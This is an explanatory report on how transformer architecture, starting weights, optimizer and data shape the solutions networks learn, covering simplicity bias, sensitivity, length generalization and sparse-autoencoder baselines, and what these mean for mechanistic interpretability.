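# How transformer architecture shapes what networks learn, and whether it can make them easier to interpret

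## What a transformer computes and what an inductive prior is

A transformer is a kind of neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and most large language models now use some version of it. A transformer's architecture is the part that engineers fix in advance, namely the operations, their order, and the size of the vectors they act on. Training sets the weights, a very large set of numbers that the architecture leaves open. It starts from random values and makes many small changes that reduce the network's error on a body of text.

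Nobody writes down the procedure that a trained network follows, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it from the network's weights and internal activity. This is made harder because many settings of the weights usually fit the same training data about equally well, and the architecture affects which of them training reaches. Researchers can therefore try to decode whatever network training produces, or change the architecture in the hope of getting one that is easier to decode. To judge the second approach, one needs to know what the network computes and what it means for training to favour one solution over another.

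### One forward pass

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" to show how a prediction builds up inside a model. For simplicity, we treat each of the five words as one token.

The equations below describe the decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT models. They follow the presentation in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and use the column-vector convention from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). They leave out bias terms and the handling of word order, which differs between models.

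$$
\begin{aligned}
x_i^{0} &= W_E\,t_i \\
x_i^{\text{mid},l} &= x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^{l,h}\,W_O^{l,h}W_V^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j^{l-1}) \\
x_i^{l} &= x_i^{\text{mid},l} + W_{\text{out}}^{l}\,g\!\left(W_{\text{in}}^{l}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})\right) \\
s &= W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_n^{L})
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the embedding. The matrix $W_E$ holds one column of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and $t_i$ picks out the column for the token at position $i$. The prompt becomes five vectors. The dimension $d$ is in the hundreds in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones.

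These vectors then pass through $L$ layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Researchers call the vector at each position the residual stream. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back in, which is the only way a block can change the stream. Elhage and colleagues call the matrix multiplication on the way into a block "reading" and the one on the way out "writing".

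Attention, the second line, moves information between positions. Each of the $H$ attention heads in a layer gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $a_{ij}$:

$$a_{ij}^{l,h} = \underset{j\le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_Q^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{l-1}))^{\top}\,(W_K^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j^{l-1}))}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The numerator is a dot product between a "query" vector from position $i$ and a "key" vector from position $j$, both of length $d_h$. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one; scores of 4, 2 and 1 become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a head at "in" puts a weight of 0.7 on "Musk" and spreads the rest over the other words, it adds to the stream at "in" a vector that is mostly a transformed copy of the stream's contents at "Musk". The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head copies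 from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form. Since $d_h$ is often only 64 or 128, each head handles only a small part of the stream's contents. Textbook descriptions stack the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, cutting that matrix into one piece per head gives exactly the sum above. Heads in the same layer run independently, and their outputs are added together.

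The MLP block, on the third line, treats each position separately. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ is a pattern, and its dot product with the normalized stream measures how well the pattern matches. The function $g$ then makes the result nonlinear; the simplest common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. What comes out is the activation $n_u$ of MLP neuron $u$, and the block's whole output is

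$$\sum_u n_u^{l}\,w_{\text{out},u}^{l},$$

where $w_{\text{out},u}$ is the fixed column of $W_{\text{out}}$ that belongs to that neuron. One can imagine a neuron that becomes active when the stream at "in" carries both a person and a birth, and whose output column raises the scores of place names. Real neurons are rarely that tidy. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

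Layer normalization, the $\mathrm{LN}$ in every line after the first, rescales the stream before a block reads it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(z) + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $z$, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and each place where the operation occurs has its own learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the vector $(3, 1, -1, -3)$ becomes about $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$, and so does $(6, 2, -2, -6)$. Some current models use a variant, RMSNorm, that doesn't subtract the mean. Elhage and colleagues show that the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb everything in the formula except the division. In both versions the divisor depends on the whole vector, so how strongly a block responds to one contribution depends on how large all the others are. Each read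 from the stream is therefore nonlinear, even though the stream itself is a plain sum.

On the last line, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at the last position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 XL, the model in Benz and colleagues' example, continues the prompt with "South Africa". To produce more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again.

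Substituting each line into the next gives

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention output}_i^{\,l} + \text{MLP output}_i^{\,l}\right).$$

The state at any layer of a transformer is the embedding plus the output of every earlier block. This property, additive composition, holds for any weights, trained or random, and lets researchers expand the model into separate paths from input to output.

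### What researchers look for inside

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a picture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) treats features as directions in a layer's activations, or weighted combinations of neurons. The term still has no settled formal definition, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) lists this gap among the field's most significant open questions.

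A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues defined it as a group of features plus the weights that join them. In one of their examples, a car detector in an image classifier uses the outputs of wheel and window detectors. In a transformer, the components are often attention heads and MLP neurons.

A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several apparently unrelated things. The same image classifier has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits harder to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

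*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a network can store three features in a plane by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, with value 1, reading along the first direction gives −0.5, a false signal that a ReLU sets to zero. If the first and second are both present with value 1, the reading for the first is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* as one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but researchers dispute how far it describes real language models.

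A layer can have polysemantic neurons without being in superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is enough to cause this. If two features each line up with one neuron in a two-neuron layer, turning both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, though the features are still at right angles and do not overlap. For the same reason, Elhage and colleagues, in the superposition work, mostly reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something in the architecture, such as the function $g$, sets the coordinate axes apart from other directions. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense.

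A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate two-layer network that researchers train on a model's activations to estimate the model's features. The first layer converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the second rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. The directions form a dictionary of candidate features, and researchers need further tests to find out whether the model uses any given one.

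### A preference among solutions that fit

*What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) introduces the subject with a puzzle: if $f(3) = 6$, what is $f(4)$? Adding three gives 7, doubling gives 8, and a constant function gives 6. For any other number, some function fits the example and gives that number. The example doesn't determine which answer is right, so if a learner gives 8 every time, its preference for 8 must come from the learner itself.

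An *inductive prior* is a learner's preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Most of the literature calls it inductive bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, describe it as a prior over functions, meaning a probability distribution that favours some kinds of function among the many that fit the data. This preference can be made concrete as a probability. Training involves chance, both in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so a training procedure $A$ and a data set $D$ together define a probability $P(f \mid D, A)$ of ending at each function $f$. If $f$ and $g$ both fit $D$, and $f$ is the more probable result, then $A$ favours $f$ over $g$ on that data.

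Language provides less artificial examples. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) considers a learner that turns statements into questions, trained on pairs such as "The zebra does chuckle" and "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules fit these pairs. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules agree on every training example but give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The main-verb rule produces "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the first-auxiliary rule produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

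Kharitonov and Chaabouni write the general situation as two rules $C_1$ and $C_2$ with $C_1(x_i) = C_2(x_i) = y_i$ on every training input and $C_1(x_i) \neq C_2(x_i)$ on at least one held-out input. The obvious measure of preference is the share of training runs, each from a different random seed, that follow one rule perfectly on the held-out inputs. This is blunt, since a network may lean towards a rule without following it perfectly. Their finer measure extends the training data with the outputs of one rule, a piece at a time, and adds up how badly the learner predicts each new piece:

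$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t) + \text{constant}$$

Here $p_{t-1}$ is the learner's prediction after training on everything before step $t$. A lower total for $C_1$ than for $C_2$ indicates a preference for $C_1$.

Both measures compare outputs, but interpretability also depends on how a network produces them. Two networks can give identical answers on every input while using different internal steps, or the same steps encoded along different directions. A prior can favour one internal organization over another without affecting behaviour, and we can detect this only by examining the network's internals.

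An inductive prior differs from *expressive power*, which is the range of functions an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. Expressive power rarely determines which solution a network learns, because most neural networks can approximate most functions (Paren, 2026, *Sometimes less is more*). Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with input $(2, 1)$ and target 10. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 10$ fit, so expressive power doesn't determine which of them the model learns. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. Starting from zero, it can only move them along $(2, 1)$, so it ends at $w = (4, 2)$.

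Writing each weight as a product, $w_i = u_iv_i$, amounts to adding a layer and doesn't change the set of functions the model can represent. But if every $u$ and $v$ starts at 0.01, gradient descent with very small steps ends near $w = (4.99, 0.02)$. A product grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the weight with the larger input becomes much larger than the other. On the new input $(0, 1)$, the original model predicts 2 and the product model predicts about 0.02, though both fit the training example perfectly. The result also depends on the starting weights. If every $u$ and $v$ starts at 1, the product model ends at $(4, 2)$, as the original model does.

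*Capability*, a third concept, is how well a particular trained network performs on some task. A prior raises capability when the solution it favours also works on new data, and lowers it otherwise. But capability is a poor guide to the prior, because the candidate solutions can all succeed on a test and so get the same score.

### Four sources, and a test for crediting one of them

A preference can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer or the data. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights, and here the term also includes the loss function, the learning rate, penalties on large weights, and the length of training. Papers name these preferences differently. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) uses "inductive bias" only for the architecture's contribution and calls the optimizer's contribution "implicit bias",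 whereas *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) uses "inductive bias" for both. In this report, "inductive prior" means a preference from any source.

Training data can also affect which solution a network learns, even when all the candidate solutions fit the data. Two data sets may each be consistent with both rules but differ in which rule they make easier to learn, for instance because one has more varied examples. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites work by Kawata and colleagues in which the diversity of the training data determines whether a transformer develops a general retrieval mechanism or a shortcut tied to fixed positions. Data from earlier training can matter too, because a model trained on a large corpus starts its next task with the resulting weights. *Coloring the Blank Slate*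 (2022) attributes certain language models' preference for hierarchical grammar rules to this earlier training and concludes that the architecture alone does not produce it.

A difference between two trained networks has four possible causes, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. From here on, a result counts as an effect of architecture only if the experiment varied the architecture and held the rest fixed. In Paren's comparison of transformers with plain MLPs, for example, the transformer has about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP at the same width setting, a learning rate one third as high, and a weight penalty and other regularization that the MLP lacks. Paren acknowledges these differences and argues that no single way of matching such different networks is clearly fair. Still, a difference in what the two networks learn could come from their size or training setup as well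 as their architecture.

Singh and colleagues' design comes much closer. They use the same small transformer and task throughout and vary the position of layer normalization, which they chose because it affects learning without changing the model's capacity. McCoy and colleagues also keep the task fixed but swap one component of the network for another.

Even then, "the rest held fixed" needs some interpretation. Networks with weight matrices of different shapes cannot share the same starting weights, so the best an experimenter can do is draw both sets by the same procedure and repeat the run with many seeds. (In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples.) A learning rate that suits one design may work very badly for another, so a researcher has to use either the same rate for both or the best rate for each, and the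 choice can change the result. And as the product model showed, an architectural preference may exist only for certain starting weights. A claim that passes the test therefore describes what the architecture does under the conditions of the study.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end. They mention image classifiers that recognize fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. On ordinary photographs, such a classifier might score about the same as one that responds to fins and scales, so test scores can't provide this understanding. Only someone who knows which rule each network learned can predict how it will respond to a fish in open water or a hand with no fish. People who want assurance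 about an AI system mostly worry about untested inputs, where its behaviour depends on which of several equally accurate solutions it learned.

Equally accurate solutions may also differ in how easy they are to interpret. A network could keep each feature on its own neuron, or spread the same features over many neurons so that each neuron has several meanings, and score about the same either way. The first solution would be much easier to analyze. If training a given architecture reliably produces the same kind of solution, an explanation of one network is a good starting point for explaining the next. Analysts may have to start over with each network if the solution depends on the random seed.

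Researchers usually train networks for performance alone and interpret them afterwards, which takes a lot of resources. According to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse autoencoders require a separate network for each layer studied, typically with more parameters than the layer itself, and the reconstructions still lose part of what the model computes. They suggest that it may be better to make interpretability a goal of training from the start, partly by changing the architecture. How much such changes can achieve depends on how strongly architecture, as opposed to data, optimizer and starting weights, determines which solution training finds.

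## The preference for simple functions that exists before training

A network with random weights already computes some function. New random weights usually give a different function, but over many draws some functions appear far more often than others. Neither the data nor the optimizer can cause this before training, so it must come from the architecture and the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

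### How often each function turns up

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, define the *prior over functions* as

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{N}(\Theta)=f]\;P_{\text{par}}(\Theta)\,d\Theta$$

Here $\Theta$ is all the weights, and $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution they are drawn from. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the network $\mathcal{N}$ computes $f$ with those weights and 0 otherwise, so $P(f)$ is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes $f$.

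For a small enough network, one can estimate this preference by counting how often each function appears among randomly sampled networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one output bit. Seven bits make 128 inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$, and the network can express almost all of them. Some functions appeared many times in a sample of ten billion networks, which would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the full range of probabilities covers 39 orders of magnitude.

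The common functions were simple. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which stores the patterns it meets in a dictionary, so that a repetitive string needs only a small one. All the high-probability functions had low complexity on this measure. A general result from algorithmic information theory puts a ceiling on the probability:

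$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

$\tilde K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest program that prints the function's outputs, because no algorithm can compute that length exactly. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a=1$, increasing $\tilde K(f)$ by ten bits lowers the upper bound by a factor of about a thousand.

The bound follows from describing functions by their probability. Anyone who knows how the weights are drawn can in principle work out $P(f)$ for every function and give each function $f$ a code of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, so likelier functions get shorter codes. The sampling procedure and the code together fully describe $f$. So if the sampling procedure has a short description, a function that needs a long description can't have a high probability.

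The bound assumes this, and also that many weight settings produce the same function. It doesn't prove that any function is more likely than any other, which is why Valle Pérez and colleagues needed the sampling experiment. The bound is also only an upper limit on a function's probability. Functions produced by randomly drawn weights mostly have probabilities near that limit, but a particular simple function can still be very rare.

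How steeply the probability falls with complexity strongly affects how well a network generalizes. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so if the probability of each function falls as $2^{-K}$, the two cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, a random network will usually compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. Mingard and colleagues tested this on networks with the activation function tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit perfectly. On simple targets, the version with the weaker preference made many more errors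 on the other 64 inputs, even though its simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function. Choosing at random among all the functions that fit did no better than guessing.

This experiment varied the scale of the starting weights and kept the architecture fixed. The architecture also matters, because with ReLU instead of tanh, the same change of scale has almost no effect on the prior.

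### Sensitivity

Those networks were not transformers. For transformers, researchers have mostly measured simplicity by how easily the output changes. The *sensitivity* of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, and *average sensitivity* is the mean over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

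where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Three functions of three bits show the range. One returns the first bit, one returns the majority value, and parity reports whether the number of ones is even.

| Input | First bit | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Each of the other six | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the input 001, for example, flipping either zero creates a majority of ones, while flipping the one doesn't change the majority. The gaps widen as the inputs get longer. On 101 bits, the averages are 1, about 8, and 101.

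*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers clustered at much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. The size of the gap therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the architecture.

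They also trained both kinds, at similar parameter counts, on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so a network's behaviour on other strings mostly reflects its prior. Sensitivity rose during training for both kinds, but the transformers still had much lower sensitivity once both had fit every label.

This helps when the true rule is insensitive. On functions that depend on only a few bits, the transformers generalized almost perfectly with 10% of the training labels wrong, while the LSTMs overfit. The preference for low sensitivity can also hurt when noise has corrupted some of the bits in the training inputs. The best predictor for noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true function, and in *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers learned that predictor instead of the true function.

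### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the preference to attention and layer normalization. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ bits, each bit gets a weight of $1/n$, and flipping one bit changes the head's output by an amount proportional to $1/n$. A head can concentrate on a few bits, which is enough for the first-bit function, but parity depends on all of them. To compute parity, the network has to turn a difference that shrinks with input length into a full change of output, so either its weights must grow with that length or something else must amplify the difference.

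Layer normalization can amplify small differences, because its divisor is tiny when a vector's entries are nearly equal. Suppose two inputs produce the vectors $(0.001, -0.001)$ and $(-0.001, 0.001)$. Ignoring the small constant $\varepsilon$, layer normalization turns them into $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so a difference of 0.002 in each entry becomes a difference of 2. But if a small change in some weight adds 0.01 to the first entry of both vectors, they become $(0.011, -0.001)$ and $(0.009, 0.001)$. Layer normalization then turns both into $(1, -1)$, and the network no longer distinguishes the two inputs.

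Weights that compute parity on long inputs are therefore surrounded by weights that compute much less sensitive functions. A random draw will almost never land on them. Gradient descent would have to find a sharp minimum, meaning a point of low error from which the error rises steeply in most directions. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as $S_{\rho,n}$, the mean squared change in the output when a random perturbation of size $\rho$ hits the weights. For a function with outputs 1 and −1, and a transformer whose width $d$ exceeds twelve times its number of layers $L$, they prove that

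$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} S_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

The last term is negligible for wide networks. For parity the fraction is always 1, so any perturbation, however small, does serious damage on long enough inputs. For majority and the first bit the fraction goes to zero, so the theorem implies no such damage.

Their experiments were consistent with this. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, the first bit and the mean. In another experiment, they trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using only 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 cases. The inferred functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially with fewer examples.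 New transformers trained on all 1,024 cases of an inferred function also reached flatter minima than those trained on the true function.

The theorem covers very long inputs and transformers in which every position can attend to every other, unlike GPT models. It describes where solutions lie, but not how training moves among them. The conclusion that sharp solutions are rarely learned also requires gradient descent to tend to find flat minima, which is a separate claim about the optimizer.

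Average sensitivity doesn't fully explain the preference, either. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count the inputs for which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. Majority has exponentially many such inputs. Parity and the first-bit function have none, since flipping the first bit always changes the output of both. They prove that for long enough inputs, the weights that compute parity or the first-bit function have zero volume, so randomly drawn weights almost surely compute neither.

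This seems odd, because transformers easily learn the first-bit function in experiments. The likely explanation is that the theorem applies only to long enough strings. It requires roughly $N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ low-sensitivity strings of length $N$, where $D is the width and $L$ is the number of layers. With a width of 512 and six layers, that is more than the total number of strings until $N$ passes 300. The proof rules out a single set of weights that works at every length, which is much harder to achieve than learning the function on 30 bits. In Kövér and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned majority reliably, and the skew toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

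*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) measures sensitivity on images and text by adding a little random noise to one image patch or one token's vector at a time, instead of flipping a bit, and counting how often the prediction changes. Transformers were less sensitive than MLPs and two kinds of convolutional network on images, and than LSTMs on text. These comparisons change the whole network, so they are evidence of a difference between architectures but don't identify which component causes it.

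### Short programs and longer inputs

Parity is also a standard example of a failure of *length generalization*, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. An LSTM can store the parity so far as a single bit and update it at each token, so the same procedure works for inputs of any length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't make these updates one after another in a single pass over an arbitrarily long input.

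One explanation uses RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer's blocks can do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that transformers tend to length-generalize on a task when a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language, solves it at every length. The restriction matters because, as Hahn and Rofin show, parity has a simple program in full RASP. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the tasks with RASP-L programs include counting, sorting, finding the most common token, and copying a sequence without repeated tokens. Addition, parity and general copying have no known RASP-L program, and transformers trained on them usually fail at new lengths. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* used the conjecture to get strong length generalization on both parity and addition. It also describes a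 task on which the conjecture predicts correctly but a rival account, a preference for sums of terms that each involve few inputs, does not.

The lack of a known program is weak evidence, since someone may still find one. Later work largely replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a formal language of programs that count positions and compare the counts. Majority has a simple C-RASP program that counts the ones and the zeros and checks which count is larger. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language (one that a machine with finitely many states can recognize) has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalized to substantially longer strings on the languages that have such a program, while accuracy on the others collapsed once strings were slightly longer than those in training.

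The theory behind this is less reassuring for predicting a particular training run. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that C-RASP programs have a guarantee of length generalization only under an idealized model of learning, in which training lengths grow without limit. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) bounds the training length needed by a polynomial in $T^K$, where $T$ is the program's numerical precision and $K$ its number of heads, so simpler programs need shorter examples. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, but it finds an exponential bound for a fragment that matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, which are closer to the ones people build.

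A more basic objection is that a short program can exist without being easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) acknowledges that a very small transformer might implement a short program by chance, but predicts that a large random one would mix many computations together chaotically. The experiments on regular languages weaken this objection for those tasks, but they don't explain how gradient descent finds the program.

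### Which components create the preference

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) changed one component at a time in untrained networks, which nearly isolates the effect of architecture. For each design, they drew random weights, ran the network on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the pattern of outputs by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures largely agreed.

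MLPs with ReLU activations almost always produced simple functions, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. Smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU, behaved nearly the same way. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, brought complexity down to some of the lowest levels observed, for every activation function and any depth. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the path that bypasses the stacked nonlinearities. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size, and width made no difference. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, increased complexity.

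Some components of a transformer push it toward simpler functions, and others toward more complex ones. A test of their combined effect used untrained GPT-2 models, which each started from one random token and generated 100 more, choosing the highest-scoring token every time. The sequences were relatively compressible, and so relatively simple. Replacing the GELU activation function with ReLU made them simpler still, while tanh and sine made them more complex.

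The preference before training also predicted what trained networks learned. On three versions of a classification task built on modular addition, ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly but generalized only on the version with the slowest-varying pattern. Some networks with other activations generalized on all three after Teney and colleagues tuned a constant multiplier in front of the activation. In another task, the label matched both a handwritten digit and a band of colour beside it. Designs with the strongest preference for simplicity used the colour, and those with an intermediate preference did best at recognizing the digit. Matching a network's preferred complexity to the task wasn't always enough, since some activations failed at every setting.

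### Architecture or gradient descent

Many researchers have credited gradient descent with the simplicity of trained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it can't be the main source, because networks also generalize when people train them by quite different methods, including some that use no gradients. Their alternative is that training behaves roughly like a random choice among all the weights that fit the data $S$. The probability of ending at a function $f$ that fits would then be

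$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)}$$

and the prior alone would determine which of the fitting functions is favoured. Mingard and colleagues report that this approximation matches the main behaviour of stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the method, on the seven-bit problem and cite a similar result for a range of data sets and architectures.

Chiang and colleagues provided more direct evidence. They drew random weights, kept the networks that happened to fit the training data, and found that these did well on test data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with a different loss function, but not after replacing the MLP with a network they had designed to have no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent can train that network, but the trained network doesn't generalize. When Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture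 that favours simple ones, it did not end at a complex solution, so the starting function alone does not explain the result.

For small classifiers, this is a strong case that generalization comes mostly from the architecture. The case is much harder to extend to language models, because nobody can keep drawing random weights for a large transformer until one set happens to predict text well. The two sides of the disagreement are also partly answering different questions. Mingard and colleagues are explaining why large networks generalize at all, and they expect gradient descent to affect how well the networks generalize. They suggest that it enables networks to learn features, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that the optimizer adds. Interpretability researchers study feature learning, which a prior over input-output functions doesn't describe.

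### Interpretable features in untrained transformers

If random networks already have structure, a method that finds structure in a trained network may be detecting structure that training did not create. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of several random versions of these models. Some random versions had the weights from before the first training step. In others, each trained matrix was replaced with random weights that had the same mean and variance.

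The features were scored automatically. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes an explanation of the feature, and then uses that explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are ones that activate it. In many settings the scores for random and trained transformers were similar, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the procedure does not give high scores to all features.

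Random weights can produce features that a language model can explain, and Heap and colleagues suggest that this may be because the structure is already in the input. Suppose a token's vector is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zero feature values and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same sparse values along new directions, so a sparse autoencoder can still look for them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

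The features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract features. A feature that responds to the word *whale* is easy to explain and earns a high score, but it is hardly evidence of a learned computation.

An untrained network with the same architecture, run on the same text, is therefore a useful baseline. Its score reflects what the architecture and the data can produce without learning, so only a trained network's excess over that score can count as evidence about training. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find more in trained models, and the gap between trained and untrained networks was wider in the smaller Pythia models. They also cite earlier work in which similar scores distinguished trained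 one-layer transformers from random ones.

### Whether simple means readable

A preference for simple functions does not necessarily make networks easier to understand. Description length and sensitivity depend only on a network's outputs, and networks with identical outputs can differ in how readable they are inside. For example, an untrained GPT-2 produces simple, repetitive sequences, but its weights contain no learned algorithm to interpret.

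Even the function itself can be simple to a person but not in these senses, or the reverse. Parity takes one sentence to explain, yet it has the highest sensitivity possible. For an example of the reverse, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model on sequences in which a single rare token always identified the label. Each sequence also had 17 common tokens, 12 that pointed to the right label and 5 that pointed to the wrong one. A person would look for the rare token, but the model relied on the common ones, because changing any one token can't change which label most of them point to. When the rare token instead appeared three times and the common tokens split 3 to 2, the model used the rare token.

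A short C-RASP program is much closer to something people can read. If a transformer generalizes to longer inputs as the program would, that is a good reason to look for the program inside it, but it doesn't show that the program is there. Weight sparsity measures the simplicity of the internal steps directly, because it counts the connections an analyst has to trace.

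## What follows from every layer adding to the same vector

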